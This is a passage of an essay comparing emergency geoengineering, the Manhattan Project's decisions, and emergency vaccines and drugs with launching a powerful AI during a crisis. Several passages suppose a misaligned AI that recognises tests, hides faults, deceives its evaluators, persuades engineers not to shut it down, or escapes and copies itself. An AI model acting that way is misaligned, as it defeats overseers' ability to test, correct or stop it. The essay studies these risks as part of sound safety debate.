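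Even a blameless country may not do whatever it likes in self-defence. Smith (2016), in *Who May Geoengineer*, compares two people defending themselves against an assassin. One shoots at the assassin, misses and hits a bystander behind a wall. The other swaps the numbers on the apartment doors so that the assassin kills a neighbour. Hitting the bystander is much easier to excuse. Smith thinks geoengineering is more like swapping the numbers, because the same cooling that protects the country also causes the harm elsewhere, often to people who did equally little to cause climate change.

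An AI launched to save the sick would be more like the bullet. If its aims were right, it could cure them without hurting anybody, so the deaths of others would play no part in the cure. But whoever launches it knows that it might kill everyone.

A desperate country probably could not deploy solar geoengineering or a powerful AI alone. Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to gain control of the Earth's temperature, and the Maldives, for example, has no frontier AI laboratory. A rich country or company would act instead and say it was acting for the poor, so it should have to explain why it had not first offered them money, vaccines or a place to live.

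### If the choice is forced

Gardiner holds that geoengineering could be wrong even if the only alternative were more harmful. Freiman (2022) disagrees in *Picking Our Poison*, arguing that if people really have to choose between catastrophic environmental harm and less harmful geoengineering, they ought to choose geoengineering.

Freiman rejects the idea that geoengineering might be unthinkable, meaning that a decent person would not even consider it, because people can't know whether to refuse an option until they know the consequences of refusing. Geoengineering might have unforeseen effects that last for a very long time, but so might climate change, so that possibility alone isn't enough to decide whether to use geoengineering. He also points out that the people who research or use geoengineering need not be the ones who failed to prevent the emergency. They may have campaigned for better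 policies and prepared a backup in case they lost.

On compensation, Freiman cites the philosopher Eric Mack's example of a hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to avoid freezing to death. The hiker may break in but must pay the owner for the damage. Freiman can therefore agree with much of what Gardiner says about debts without accepting that anyone should allow the greater harm.

His conclusion is hard to reject if the condition is true. Letting more people die to keep one's own record clean seems self-absorbed, and the person spared the decision is rarely the one who dies. But the argument is explicitly conditional, and most of the dispute about AI is over the condition. There must be no safer option left, and launching must be less harmful, which premise 4 asserts but nobody has established. If an engineered virus were certain to kill half of humanity and an AI with a 5% launch risk would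 probably stop it, Freiman's reasoning would favour the launch. It would not justify a launch by a company that merely expects governments to neglect the climate. And if the launch killed everyone, nobody could pay for the damage as the hiker does.

### Who declares the emergency

A plan to hold a dangerous technology in reserve depends on people recognising the emergency when it arrives. In *Climate emergencies do not justify engineering the climate*, Sillmann, Lenton and colleagues (2015) argue that people probably won't recognise it, and that aerosols would be a poor response to most of the emergencies the paper considers.

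Many people imagine a climate emergency as a tipping point, at which part of the climate system shifts into a different state. Ice sheets and rainforests change slowly and give no reliable warning, and by the time anyone notices, returning the planet to its earlier temperature may not restore them. Sillmann and colleagues cite evidence that the West Antarctic ice sheet had already passed its tipping point during the previous twenty years, without anyone declaring an emergency. A monsoon can shift quickly, but this is a regional problem, while aerosols change the whole planet's climate and could disrupt rainfall further. Scientists would also have to choose the aerosol dose using the same climate models that had failed to predict the tipping point.

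It is already hard to tell whether climate change caused a particular storm, drought or heatwave. After an aerosol injection, it would also be hard to show that the aerosols had prevented one of these events or had not caused a later one. If the emergency is a food shortage, a broken supply chain or unrest, cooling the air does little to end it.

Sillmann and colleagues say that an emergency is something people declare, based on values and interests as well as facts, and that declaring one allows leaders to suspend normal politics. Their co-author Joshua Horton makes a similar case in *The Emergency Framing of Solar Geoengineering* (2015). He writes that an emergency combines a high risk, a sense of urgency and a feeling that the response is necessary, and that people can disagree about all of these. He notes that the Roman Republic appointed dictators for short crises until the office helped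 to destroy the republic, and that India's government suspended civil rights from 1975 to 1977 to deal with an "internal disturbance".

Horton relied on a 2013 assessment that found no tipping point that was at once likely, abrupt and highly damaging. Scientists have become more worried since then, and Erbach lists the collapse of a major Atlantic current among the risks of passing 1.5°C. But greater danger does not make it clear when to act. Crutzen said his escape route might be needed if, for example, warming exceeded 0.2°C a decade. The present rate is well above that, and governments have not treated it as the signal to act.

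Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* argues that politicians are more likely to use the technology in a fake emergency than a real one. Activists already describe every disaster as proof of a crisis, and voters dislike expensive remedies, so a cheap, dramatic remedy would tempt any government. The essay says a real climate catastrophe would most likely come from suddenly stopping solar geoengineering after it had begun. It also calls the effects of climate change on societies marginal so far, which many climate scientists would dispute, but its argument about politics doesn't depend on that claim.

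Some emergencies, such as plagues, are easier to identify. Hospitals can count the victims, and governments can agree beforehand on the number of cases or the death rate that would justify unusual measures. The danger from a rival's AI is more like a tipping point, because it might become visible only when it was too late. A laboratory that had failed to see the danger coming would also be relying on the same staff and methods to judge whether its own AI was safe. If the crisis ended after the laboratory deployed its AI, it could be hard to tell whether the AI had ended it.

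Horton does not oppose geoengineering as such. He prefers "peak shaving", in which governments would slowly add a modest amount of aerosol while cutting emissions, then reduce the aerosol as greenhouse-gas levels came under control. The nearest equivalent for AI is to extend a system's authority in stages during ordinary times, when its operators can stop without causing serious harm.

### Geoengineering in 2026

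In October 2026 more than 250 people met in Reykjavik for a summit on deliberate intervention in the climate. Joshua Elliott, whose programme at the non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy organised it, said it was increasingly clear "that we are screwed" (Heatmap News, *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland*, 2026). Schmidt expressed the same despair about climate policy when he said he would rather bet on AI.

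Private companies have moved faster than regulation. Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American start-up, raised $60 million in October 2025, not much less than the £56.8 million that a British government agency had committed to 21 research projects that May. E&E News' *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* describes its product as silica spheres half a micron wide, which it would release about 11 miles up. *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules* (Hiar, 2026) reports that the company has published its own safety principles. Stardust has told DW that it would work only with governments that have adequate regulations, and would leave deployment decisions to them. But SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments* lists the place, type and status of Stardust's outdoor work as undisclosed.

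A smaller company, Make Sunsets, sells "cooling credits" and releases sulphur dioxide from balloons. When American regulators demanded information, it disclosed that it had released about 0.1 tons, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*. Pinatubo released well over a hundred million times as much. Kloosterman (2026) reports in *What happened to Make Sunsets?* that the company has 13 months of cash left.

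Governments have not agreed on what solar geoengineering to allow. Countries in the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted what amounts to a moratorium on outdoor activities, but no treaty covers the whole subject. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) finds that the UN Environment Assembly has considered two resolutions and adopted neither, and that states and companies increasingly want the technology for strategic advantage. The European Parliament wants a moratorium on its use. Hundreds of researchers have signed a call for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, which would also end public funding for its development.

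Public opposition helped stop planned outdoor experiments in Sweden and California, even though such experiments use too little material to affect the climate. AI developers face much less resistance. OpenAI ran the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in without comparable public debate beforehand.

The non-profit Reflective published a more orderly plan in September. Gruener (2026) writes in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* that nobody yet knows whether the world could ever use aerosols responsibly, and that the plan sets out 45 research activities to help answer that. Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap* begins with two to three years of work on existing evidence, followed by four to eight years of small outdoor experiments, and then four to eleven years of tests of how aerosols spread around the world. Cooling the planet would begin only after these phases, under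 close observation. If the phases ran one after another, the preparation would take 10 to 22 years and cost between about $370 million and $1.4 billion. The plan includes gates between phases, where researchers could stop.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A kilogram of sulphur dioxide behaves in much the same way whether or not more follows, so scientists can learn from a small release how the droplets form and grow. A small or restricted AI is a poorer guide to a powerful one, because new abilities can appear as systems grow and some dangers arise only when a system has the means to act on its aims. Small aerosol tests also have limits. Erbach warns that it may be impossible to assess all the effects of full-scale use in advance, and the Royal Society thinks it might take decades to detect the effect on surface temperatures with confidence. Still, researchers could learn a great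 deal from small tests before anyone took the largest risk.

Aerosols also disappear on their own. If the first year of injections disrupted the monsoon, governments could stop, and most of the particles would be gone within a few years. An escaped AI might copy itself and become harder to remove over time. The advantage of aerosols shrinks as they mask more warming, because that warming would return quickly after a sudden stop. For this reason, *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements* (2026) would require any aerosol system to allow both a rapid shutdown and a gradual one lasting up to a decade.

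The objections to solar geoengineering that concern control, testing and irreversibility are stronger when applied to a misaligned superintelligence. Such an AI might recognise a test, hide a fault or persuade an engineer not to shut it down, which the particles used in geoengineering can't do. People may misuse geoengineering, and companies may lobby for it, but its opponents would only have to overcome other people. A bad outcome from geoengineering could also be terrible without ending humanity.

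Critics of solar geoengineering complain that it treats a symptom, and people might have to keep using aerosols for a century while the cause remained. A powerful AI might avoid this objection by finding a cheap way to take carbon dioxide out of the air or a vaccine that ended a plague, since the cure would still work after the AI was switched off. But an AI that only proposed designs could often supply such a cure without a desperate deployment.

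## The atomic bomb: a project that outlived its emergency

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, began as preparation for an emergency. Many of its scientists feared that Nazi Germany would build a bomb first, and some wanted an Allied bomb only as a deterrent. Germany never came close to building one and surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first American bomb was ready. In August the United States dropped two bombs on Japan, which had no prospect of building its own.

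### How the German threat faded

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first. German chemists had discovered in December 1938 that uranium nuclei can split, and by the following April the German war office had a secret project. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, advised the British government that no shelter would protect people from a uranium bomb. They thought the best defence was to threaten Germany with a similar weapon. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, still considers the race against Germany a reasonable choice, given what the scientists knew.

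In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. Compton had no intelligence about German work, as the historian Wellerstein (2015) points out in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* He assumed that German scientists knew what the Americans knew, and his warning also supported the larger programme he wanted. At about the same time, the Germans decided that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare. The Americans, by contrast, spent over a hundred times as much in the next three years as in the previous three.

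The project's leaders learned gradually that Germany was not close to building a bomb. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress, since its agents could see no sign of the industry a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he agreed a German bomb was unlikely but could not consider the matter settled while definite doubts remained. In February Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race, but by June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November Samuel Goudsmit, the chief scientist of a mission that inspected captured German laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Groves apparently remained unconvinced until the Allies had seized the remaining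 materials and scientists in the spring of 1945.

Groves had a point, because failing to find a secret programme does not prove there isn't one. But if a threat is terrible enough, even a small chance that it is real can seem to justify carrying on. Wellerstein writes that the possibility of a German bomb "could be used to justify nearly anything". A laboratory that builds a dangerous AI to forestall a rival could easily reason the same way long after the rival had given up.

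### The scientist who left

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the project to deter Hitler, and worked in the British team at Los Alamos, where the bombs were designed. In March 1944 he heard Groves remark over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. Once it was clear that Germany had abandoned its own bomb project, Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. Holdren, in *Joseph Rotblat (1908-2005)*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

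The head of security at Los Alamos had a file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Poland and give the bomb's secrets to the Soviets. Rotblat easily disproved the accusations, but the security chief still forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was going. He was the only one leaving because the project had lost its original purpose, and his colleagues were the people who most needed to hear that. Instead, he had to tell them that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland.

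In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 article, Rotblat describes why others stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the theory would prove correct, and these scientists wanted to postpone any debate about using the bomb until after the test. Others hoped to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let someone else decide how to use their work.

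A project can find a good new purpose after its first one disappears, as when a hospital built for an epidemic treats other patients, but the new purpose needs its own justification. Deterring a nuclear-armed Hitler is very different from using the bomb first against a country that doesn't have one. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime science, told President Roosevelt in 1943 that a shift from Germany to Japan would change the project's emphasis. According to the physicist Leo Szilard, James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, said that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. That was a worse reason for using the bomb, because the money had already been spent and using the bomb wouldn't recover it.

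### Whether the first test could ignite the atmosphere

In July 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss a bomb powered by fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Edward Teller, Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski among those present. Teller asked whether an atomic explosion could make the nitrogen in the air fuse. If the reaction heated the surrounding air enough to keep going, it might spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the meeting, took a train to Michigan to tell Arthur Compton about this possibility.

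Bethe told Horgan in an interview that he had worked through the problem and found ignition "incredibly unlikely" (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). Nitrogen nuclei are positively charged and repel one another, so they rarely fuse unless they collide at enormous speed. When two do fuse, the fragments heat the surrounding nuclei, which pass some of their energy to electrons. The electrons give off X-rays, most of which escape because air is largely transparent to them. To spread, the reaction would have to produce energy faster than the X-rays carried it away.

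Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the full calculation in a secret report. They compared the two rates in a "safety factor":

safety factor = energy lost per second / energy gained per second.

Ignition requires a safety factor below 1. The three men deliberately exaggerated the danger, for instance by assuming that nitrogen nuclei fuse about as readily as their size allows. Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The lowest safety factor was about 1.6, at more than 100 billion degrees. To heat enough air to that temperature, a bomb would have had to split about 1,500 tonnes of uranium or plutonium completely, while the first test bomb split roughly one kilogram.

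This report is dated August 1946, 13 months after the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test of 16 July 1945. Its last sentence cites the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experimental evidence, and calls further work "highly desirable". Writers often treat the report as the last check before Trinity. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) puts the findings about six months before the test, and Häggström writes as if the project went ahead in spite of the report's closing caution, which had not yet been written.

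Before the test, the project had Bethe's estimate and Konopinski's wartime calculations. According to Time's *The Work of Many Men*, Teller later said those calculations had settled the question. But the project had not measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how physicists at Oak Ridge made those measurements in the 1950s and found fusion less likely than the report had assumed. Häggström has the order wrong, but part of his point still holds, because the experimental evidence was inadequate in 1946 and no better in 1945.

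Some participants were more confident than others. Bethe told Horgan that he had been completely certain and worried only that a component he had helped to design would fail. Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. When James Conant, one of the project's senior leaders, saw the flash, he thought for an instant that it had. Three months later, Teller wrote to Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions had rested on longer extrapolations. But Teller was arguing for the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a reason to overstate the difference.

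### Compton's three in a million

Popular accounts often say that Compton set a limit on the acceptable risk. The source is a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton would let the project proceed only if the chance of destroying the world was less than three in a million. Horgan instead reports odds of slightly less than one in three million, about a ninth of that.

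There are good reasons to doubt both versions. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" but simply impossible. Philip Ball, writing in Nautilus, even wonders how much of the interview took place, because many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how the project's leaders made their decision. The memoir is better evidence of Compton's priorities, since he wrote there that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

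Taken literally, a risk of three in a million was not negligible. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, it amounted to an average of some 7,000 deaths, before counting future generations. It also required great confidence in the calculation itself. Suppose there was a 1% chance that the physicists had made a serious mistake and that, if they had, there was a one-in-a-thousand chance that the air would ignite. The risk from mistakes alone would be

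0.01 × 0.001 = 10 in a million,

more than three times Compton's supposed limit.

Ord gives an example of such a mistake. In 1954, American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of five million tons of TNT, but it released three times as much. They had assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing, but it contributed more than the other. Ord therefore doubts that the earlier team managed the ignition risk well enough, even though its answer was correct.

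An error of that size in the predicted explosion would not have ignited the air, because the first bomb was far too small. An overlooked reaction is a more serious worry. Wiescher and Langanke point out that the 1946 report omitted one, in which neutrons from the bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon. That reaction could not ignite the atmosphere, but by the 1960s nuclear tests had roughly doubled the proportion of radioactive carbon in the air.

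### The scientists' objections

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, sent the government a report on how to use the bomb. They argued that the United States could not keep the science secret for long and that a surprise attack on Japan would begin an arms race and make other countries trust American promises less. They recommended demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of many nations. If Japan still refused to surrender, the United States might use the bomb with the approval of other countries and its own public.

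A government panel of Compton, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence considered a demonstration the same month and concluded that none was likely to end the war. The bomb might fail in front of its audience, and an explosion that destroyed nothing might not impress Japan's leaders. The United States would also have used up one of very few bombs.

Szilard, who had helped to start the American project, then organised a petition to President Truman. He and 69 colleagues signed the final version on 17 July, the day after Trinity. They asked Truman to consider the danger of an arms race, and not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms in detail. The petition never reached Truman. On 26 July the Allies publicly demanded Japan's unconditional surrender and threatened "prompt and utter destruction", but did not mention a new weapon.

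Nobody tried a demonstration, so the scientists may have been wrong about what it would achieve. But they had thought about the long-term consequences more carefully than most of the officials. Ord thinks Roosevelt made a large mistake by excluding them from policy discussions. They had less influence than their importance to the project might suggest, because once they had made the bomb, the government no longer needed their agreement to use it.

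### Whether the bombing saved lives

About 140,000 people had died in Hiroshima by the end of 1945, and Ord puts the toll in Nagasaki at about 60% of that. In 1947 Stimson defended the bombing in a magazine article, writing that an invasion of Japan might have caused over a million American casualties, including the wounded. Wartime estimates varied enormously. In June 1945 military planners expected about 40,000 American deaths, but a study for the War Department the following month suggested at least 400,000. Japanese deaths would probably have been much higher than American ones. If the choice had been between invading and dropping the bombs, the bombs would probably have killed fewer people.

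But the invasion was not planned to begin until 1 November, 12 weeks after Hiroshima. In that time the United States could have let Japan keep its emperor, waited for the Soviet Union to enter the war, continued its blockade and conventional bombing, or given an explicit warning. It could still have used the bomb if these measures failed. *The Decision to Use the Bomb*, Walker's 1990 survey of historical research, found a consensus that the bomb was not needed to avoid an invasion and end the war fairly soon, and that Truman and his advisers knew of alternatives.

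Barton Bernstein argues that none of the alternatives to the bomb would have ended the war as quickly, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Hiroshima at 60*. His view is compatible with Walker's, because the bomb could have ended the war sooner without being the only way to prevent an invasion. Some revisionist historians argue that Truman used it mainly to intimidate the Soviet Union, but *Historical Inquiry and the Public Memory* reports that most historians accept Bernstein's view that intimidation was a "bonus" and not the main reason.

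The dispute over lives saved therefore depends largely on how many people would have died during the extra weeks or months. Soldiers were still fighting, and civilians were dying under Japanese occupation and American bombing. A blockade would also have starved many Japanese. But the United States eventually let the emperor stay, so it might have lost little by offering this earlier. Defenders of the bombing reply that such an offer might have failed. Even after both bombs and a Soviet attack, half of Japan's war council wanted further concessions, such as no foreign occupation, until the emperor intervened.

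The bomb was therefore not a last resort, though it may have been the option that killed the fewest people. Walzer, whose account of supreme emergency is stricter, condemned the bombing because Japan no longer threatened anything comparable to a Nazi victory. He thought the United States should have sought a negotiated end to the war instead of killing civilians to force unconditional surrender.

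### What could not be undone

Soviet spies had passed on many of the project's secrets even before Trinity, and Ord cites estimates that their spying sped up the Soviet bomb by one or two years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, followed by Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. By then both superpowers had hydrogen bombs, some of them more than a thousand times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima.

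The physicist Niels Bohr foresaw an arms race and wanted the United States and Britain to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it. Churchill refused. Ord thinks sharing the secret would have given away little, since the Soviets already had much of it, though it might not have prevented the Cold War. After the war the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose study appears in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023), find that such radical plans can win broad support, though that support may be tenuous and cynical.

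Some consequences proved partly reversible. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 today, and South Africa dismantled its arsenal. But no treaty can erase the knowledge of how to build a bomb. Defenders of the Manhattan Project can reasonably argue that this knowledge would have spread anyway, because scientists had published the discovery of fission before the war. Nuclear weapons were already possible, but the project produced them sooner and showed every other government that they worked.

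### How far the comparison with AI holds

The physicists could estimate the risk of igniting the atmosphere from known laws, without setting off a bomb. They could exaggerate each danger and check whether the reaction still died out, and nitrogen nuclei would behave the same way in a desert as in a laboratory. Bethe could therefore reasonably call ignition impossible. No AI developer can yet rule out a catastrophic launch, because nobody has an equivalent calculation for an AI. No known equation predicts a system's aims from its training, and researchers cannot find a margin of safety by assuming the worst about those aims, because the worst case is a capable system that would deceive them.

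Developers nevertheless launch systems with similar caveats. Häggström compares the last sentence of the 1946 report with OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, the model it released in 2023. OpenAI concluded that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but added that it needed more research to fully characterise the risks. GPT-4 caused no catastrophe and was much less capable than the systems of 2026. Still, the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that the checks were adequate, both for GPT-4 and for the Trinity test.

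An AI laboratory deciding whether to deploy a powerful system would be in a similar position to the Manhattan Project. There, a small group secretly judged a risk to everyone, without the consent of the people it might kill. The group also had a deadline, because Truman wanted to know whether the bomb worked before he opened talks with Stalin and Churchill at Potsdam, which were due to start the day after Trinity. An AI laboratory may be hurried by investors or a pandemic instead. Ord suggests that the Manhattan Project could have asked a second team to analyse the ignition problem independently and a "red team" to make the strongest case against proceeding. An AI laboratory could bring in outsiders to do both, but they would need access to the system well before an emergency began.

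Soviet spying also weakens the case for building a superintelligence quickly and pausing before launching it. Ord estimates that important ideas would leak from even a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos within about two months to two years. A laboratory that left its safety work until the system was nearly finished might then have a rival close behind and almost no time to pause. Ord concludes that safety research has to proceed alongside capabilities research.

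A bomb can deter an enemy without leaving its bunker, as Rotblat hoped, but a dangerous AI might have to act in the world to stop a rival. A laboratory that builds such an AI to stop a rival therefore has more reason than Groves did to decide at the outset what evidence about the rival would lead it to end the project. It should let someone outside the laboratory judge that evidence, and let its staff tell one another when they think the original reason for the project no longer holds.

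## Emergency vaccines, untested drugs and released organisms

The United States kept building the atomic bomb after the German threat had gone, but in December 1976 it stopped an emergency vaccination programme because the feared pandemic had not come. Doctors and regulators often have to act before they know how dangerous a disease is or whether the remedy is safe. They have found ways to do this quickly, but most depend on being able to stop the intervention.

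### The swine flu programme of 1976

Early in 1976 a new influenza virus infected more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, a New Jersey army base, and killed one of them. It resembled the virus of the 1918 pandemic, and people under 50 had no antibodies to it. In March an advisory committee concluded that a pandemic was possible, and David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), proposed vaccinating the whole population. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, recall that the CDC compared the danger with the milder pandemics of 1957 and 1968, but that a member of the Health Secretary's staff invoked the 1918 pandemic in a memo to the White House. The committee had concluded only that a pandemic was possible, but according to a study for the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (1978), the Secretary, David Mathews, passed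 on a projection of a million American deaths.

The officials had one good reason to hurry. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs. They had just finished the next winter's supply and were about to slaughter the roosters, after which they could not have restarted production for several months. This was a reason to make the vaccine at once, but not to commit to injecting it. One member of the committee wanted to stockpile it instead, which would have let officials decide later whether to use it. Sencer and Millar answer that officials expected the virus to spread faster than they could organise a campaign against it.

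The field trials were the largest yet for an influenza vaccine, and they found no serious danger. Health workers then vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks. Some developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. The syndrome kills 3–10% of patients and leaves a fifth unable to walk after six months, according to *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination*. Investigators counted 532 cases among the vaccinated. Some would have occurred anyway, and *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the increase at one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 in all.

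Trials could hardly have found such a rare effect. If n volunteers show no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so ruling out a risk of one in 100,000 would have taken about 300,000 volunteers without a case. The CDC found the effect because it had set up a system to look for side effects during the campaign. Sencer and Millar call that system the programme's "Trojan horse".

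Officials suspended the vaccinations on 16 December. Nobody had found the virus spreading, so the vaccine had no benefit to justify even a small risk. The decision to begin is easier to defend than its reputation suggests. Vaccinating 200 million people would have caused about 2,000 cases of Guillain-Barré and perhaps 60 to 200 deaths. If a pandemic would have killed a million Americans and the vaccine would have saved half of them, then even at a one-in-a-thousand chance of that pandemic, vaccination would have prevented 500 deaths in expectation. By December the chance was much lower than it had seemed in March.

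Sencer lost his job over the programme, so he had reason to defend it. He and Millar still think that when lives are at stake, doing too much is better than doing too little. That is sensible when doing too much costs $137 million and makes several hundred people ill, but it is no guide to using a remedy that might kill everyone.

### The Covid-19 vaccines

Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December that year. Vaccines had usually taken about ten years to develop. Much of the time saved was time earlier developers had spent waiting for money or paperwork. Governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, companies overlapped the stages of their trials, and regulators read the results as they came in. Researchers had already worked for years on related viruses and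 on the messenger-RNA method that the fastest vaccines used.

Pfizer's main Covid-19 vaccine trial had about 43,000 participants and Moderna's had about 30,000. In each, half of the participants received a placebo. In Pfizer's trial, 162 people in the placebo group fell ill with Covid-19, compared with eight in the vaccine group, an efficacy of 95%.

Regulators did shorten the follow-up. The American authorities required a median of two months after the last dose, instead of the usual six months or more. They reasoned that most vaccine side effects appear within six weeks. This left rare and late effects uncertain. Pfizer's trial gave the vaccine to almost 22,000 people, so even if none of them had a particular side effect, it could still have affected one in 7,500 people.

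Health agencies therefore kept monitoring the vaccines after they went into use. In April 2021 American regulators paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after six cases of a rare blood clot among nearly seven million recipients, and ten days later they allowed it again with a warning. Several countries also stopped offering Moderna's vaccine to young men, who had the highest risk of heart inflammation, and gave them a different one.

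Estimates of how many lives the vaccines saved depend heavily on the model. A team at Imperial College London estimated 14.4 million in the first year based on reported Covid-19 deaths, and 19.8 million based on excess deaths. John Ioannidis and colleagues assumed that the virus was less deadly and estimated 2.5 million by late 2024. Even that is far more than any credible estimate of the deaths the vaccines caused.

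When Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in two days in January 2020, nobody knew which vaccines would succeed. People who favour faster action can point out that more than 1.8 million people had died of Covid-19 by the end of the year, and that many of them would have lived if doctors had used Moderna's vaccine at once. But a vaccine from the German company CureVac, which used similar technology, had an efficacy of only 48%, and Australian researchers abandoned theirs because it made recipients test falsely positive for HIV.

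A better proposal was to keep the test but speed it up by deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers. This might have shown some months earlier whether a vaccine worked. It would have put more risk on a few hundred people who had agreed to it.

### Untested drugs against Ebola

The Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in late 2013 killed more than 11,000 people. Doctors had no approved drug or vaccine for the disease. In the summer of 2014, two American aid workers recovered after receiving ZMapp, a mixture of antibodies that nobody had yet tested for safety in people. Others then asked for it too.

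On 11 August the World Health Organization (WHO) held a panel on whether doctors could offer such treatments. The experts agreed unanimously that they could, with conditions, according to UN News' *Ebola* (2014). *Ethical considerations for use of unregistered interventions for Ebola virus disease (EVD)* (2014), published by the WHO, lists the conditions. Doctors had to be open about the treatment, obtain the patient's informed consent, leave the patient free to refuse, protect confidentiality and dignity, and involve the community. They also had a moral duty to collect and share all their data, even from a single patient treated on compassionate grounds. In 2016 the WHO added that doctors could use such treatments only if no proven treatment existed, a proper trial could not start immediately, laboratory or animal studies offered some support, and an ethics committee approved.

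The duty to collect data proved useful in the next large epidemic. From November 2018, researchers in eastern Congo randomly assigned patients to ZMapp or one of three newer drugs. Among the 681 patients enrolled, about 50% of those given ZMapp and 53% of those given remdesivir, an antiviral, died within 28 days, compared with 35% of those given the antibody mAb114 and 34% of those given REGN-EB3, a mixture of three antibodies. In August 2019 an independent board reviewed the results for 499 patients and stopped the comparison, and the researchers offered the two better drugs to everyone still in the trial.

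Without the trial, doctors might have kept using ZMapp as their first choice. Two recoveries were very weak evidence, because if half of all patients survive anyway, two patients on a useless drug will both recover a quarter of the time.

Doctors faced the same problem again in 2026, when an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a less common cause of Ebola disease, began in eastern Congo. The virus had no specific treatment or vaccine, and it had killed 438 people by 2 July, when the first patient joined a treatment trial (Neergaard, *Researchers launch study on Ebola treatments as Congo outbreak worsens*, 2026). By 1 August there had been 3,748 cases and 1,657 deaths (allAfrica, *New Ebola Vaccine Trial Launches As Outbreak Spreads in DR Congo*, 2026). Even so, volunteers in Britain received the first vaccine made for this virus before anyone in Congo did. In November expert groups advised adding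 two such vaccines to a trial within the outbreak (WHO, *Two new candidate vaccines to join Ebola trial as treatment research advances*, 2026).

Until a trial has results, nobody knows whether a new drug is better or worse than supportive care, which saves some patients. A dying patient in Congo could still fairly object to waiting, but in an outbreak, a trial can also get the drug to some patients immediately.

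### What lets medicine act quickly

Doctors can hurry because they give a new drug to a few people first, so they can notice a mistake before it harms everyone. If a drug kills one patient in ten and 20 volunteers take it, the chance of at least one death is 88%, and on average two will die before the doctors stop. If a million people took the same drug on the same day, about 100,000 would die.

A small trial can give warning only if the harm to the first patients is separate from the harm to the rest. A trial of a misaligned AI that could kill everyone gives no such warning, because its first victims might include the people who were supposed to stop it. Developers can learn a great deal from a small trial when the possible harms are more ordinary, such as bad medical advice or faulty code.

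Consent also depends on separate harms, since a volunteer who accepts an untested vaccine does not impose it on her neighbour.

Someone must also record the results, have something to compare them with, and have the authority to stop. In the Congo trial, a board independent of the researchers had that authority, whereas in 1976 it belonged to officials whose president had announced the programme at a press conference and been photographed getting his own injection. Sencer and Millar think the president's involvement made the programme harder to modify or stop. An AI launch would also be harder to modify or stop if a head of government had promised that it would end a plague.

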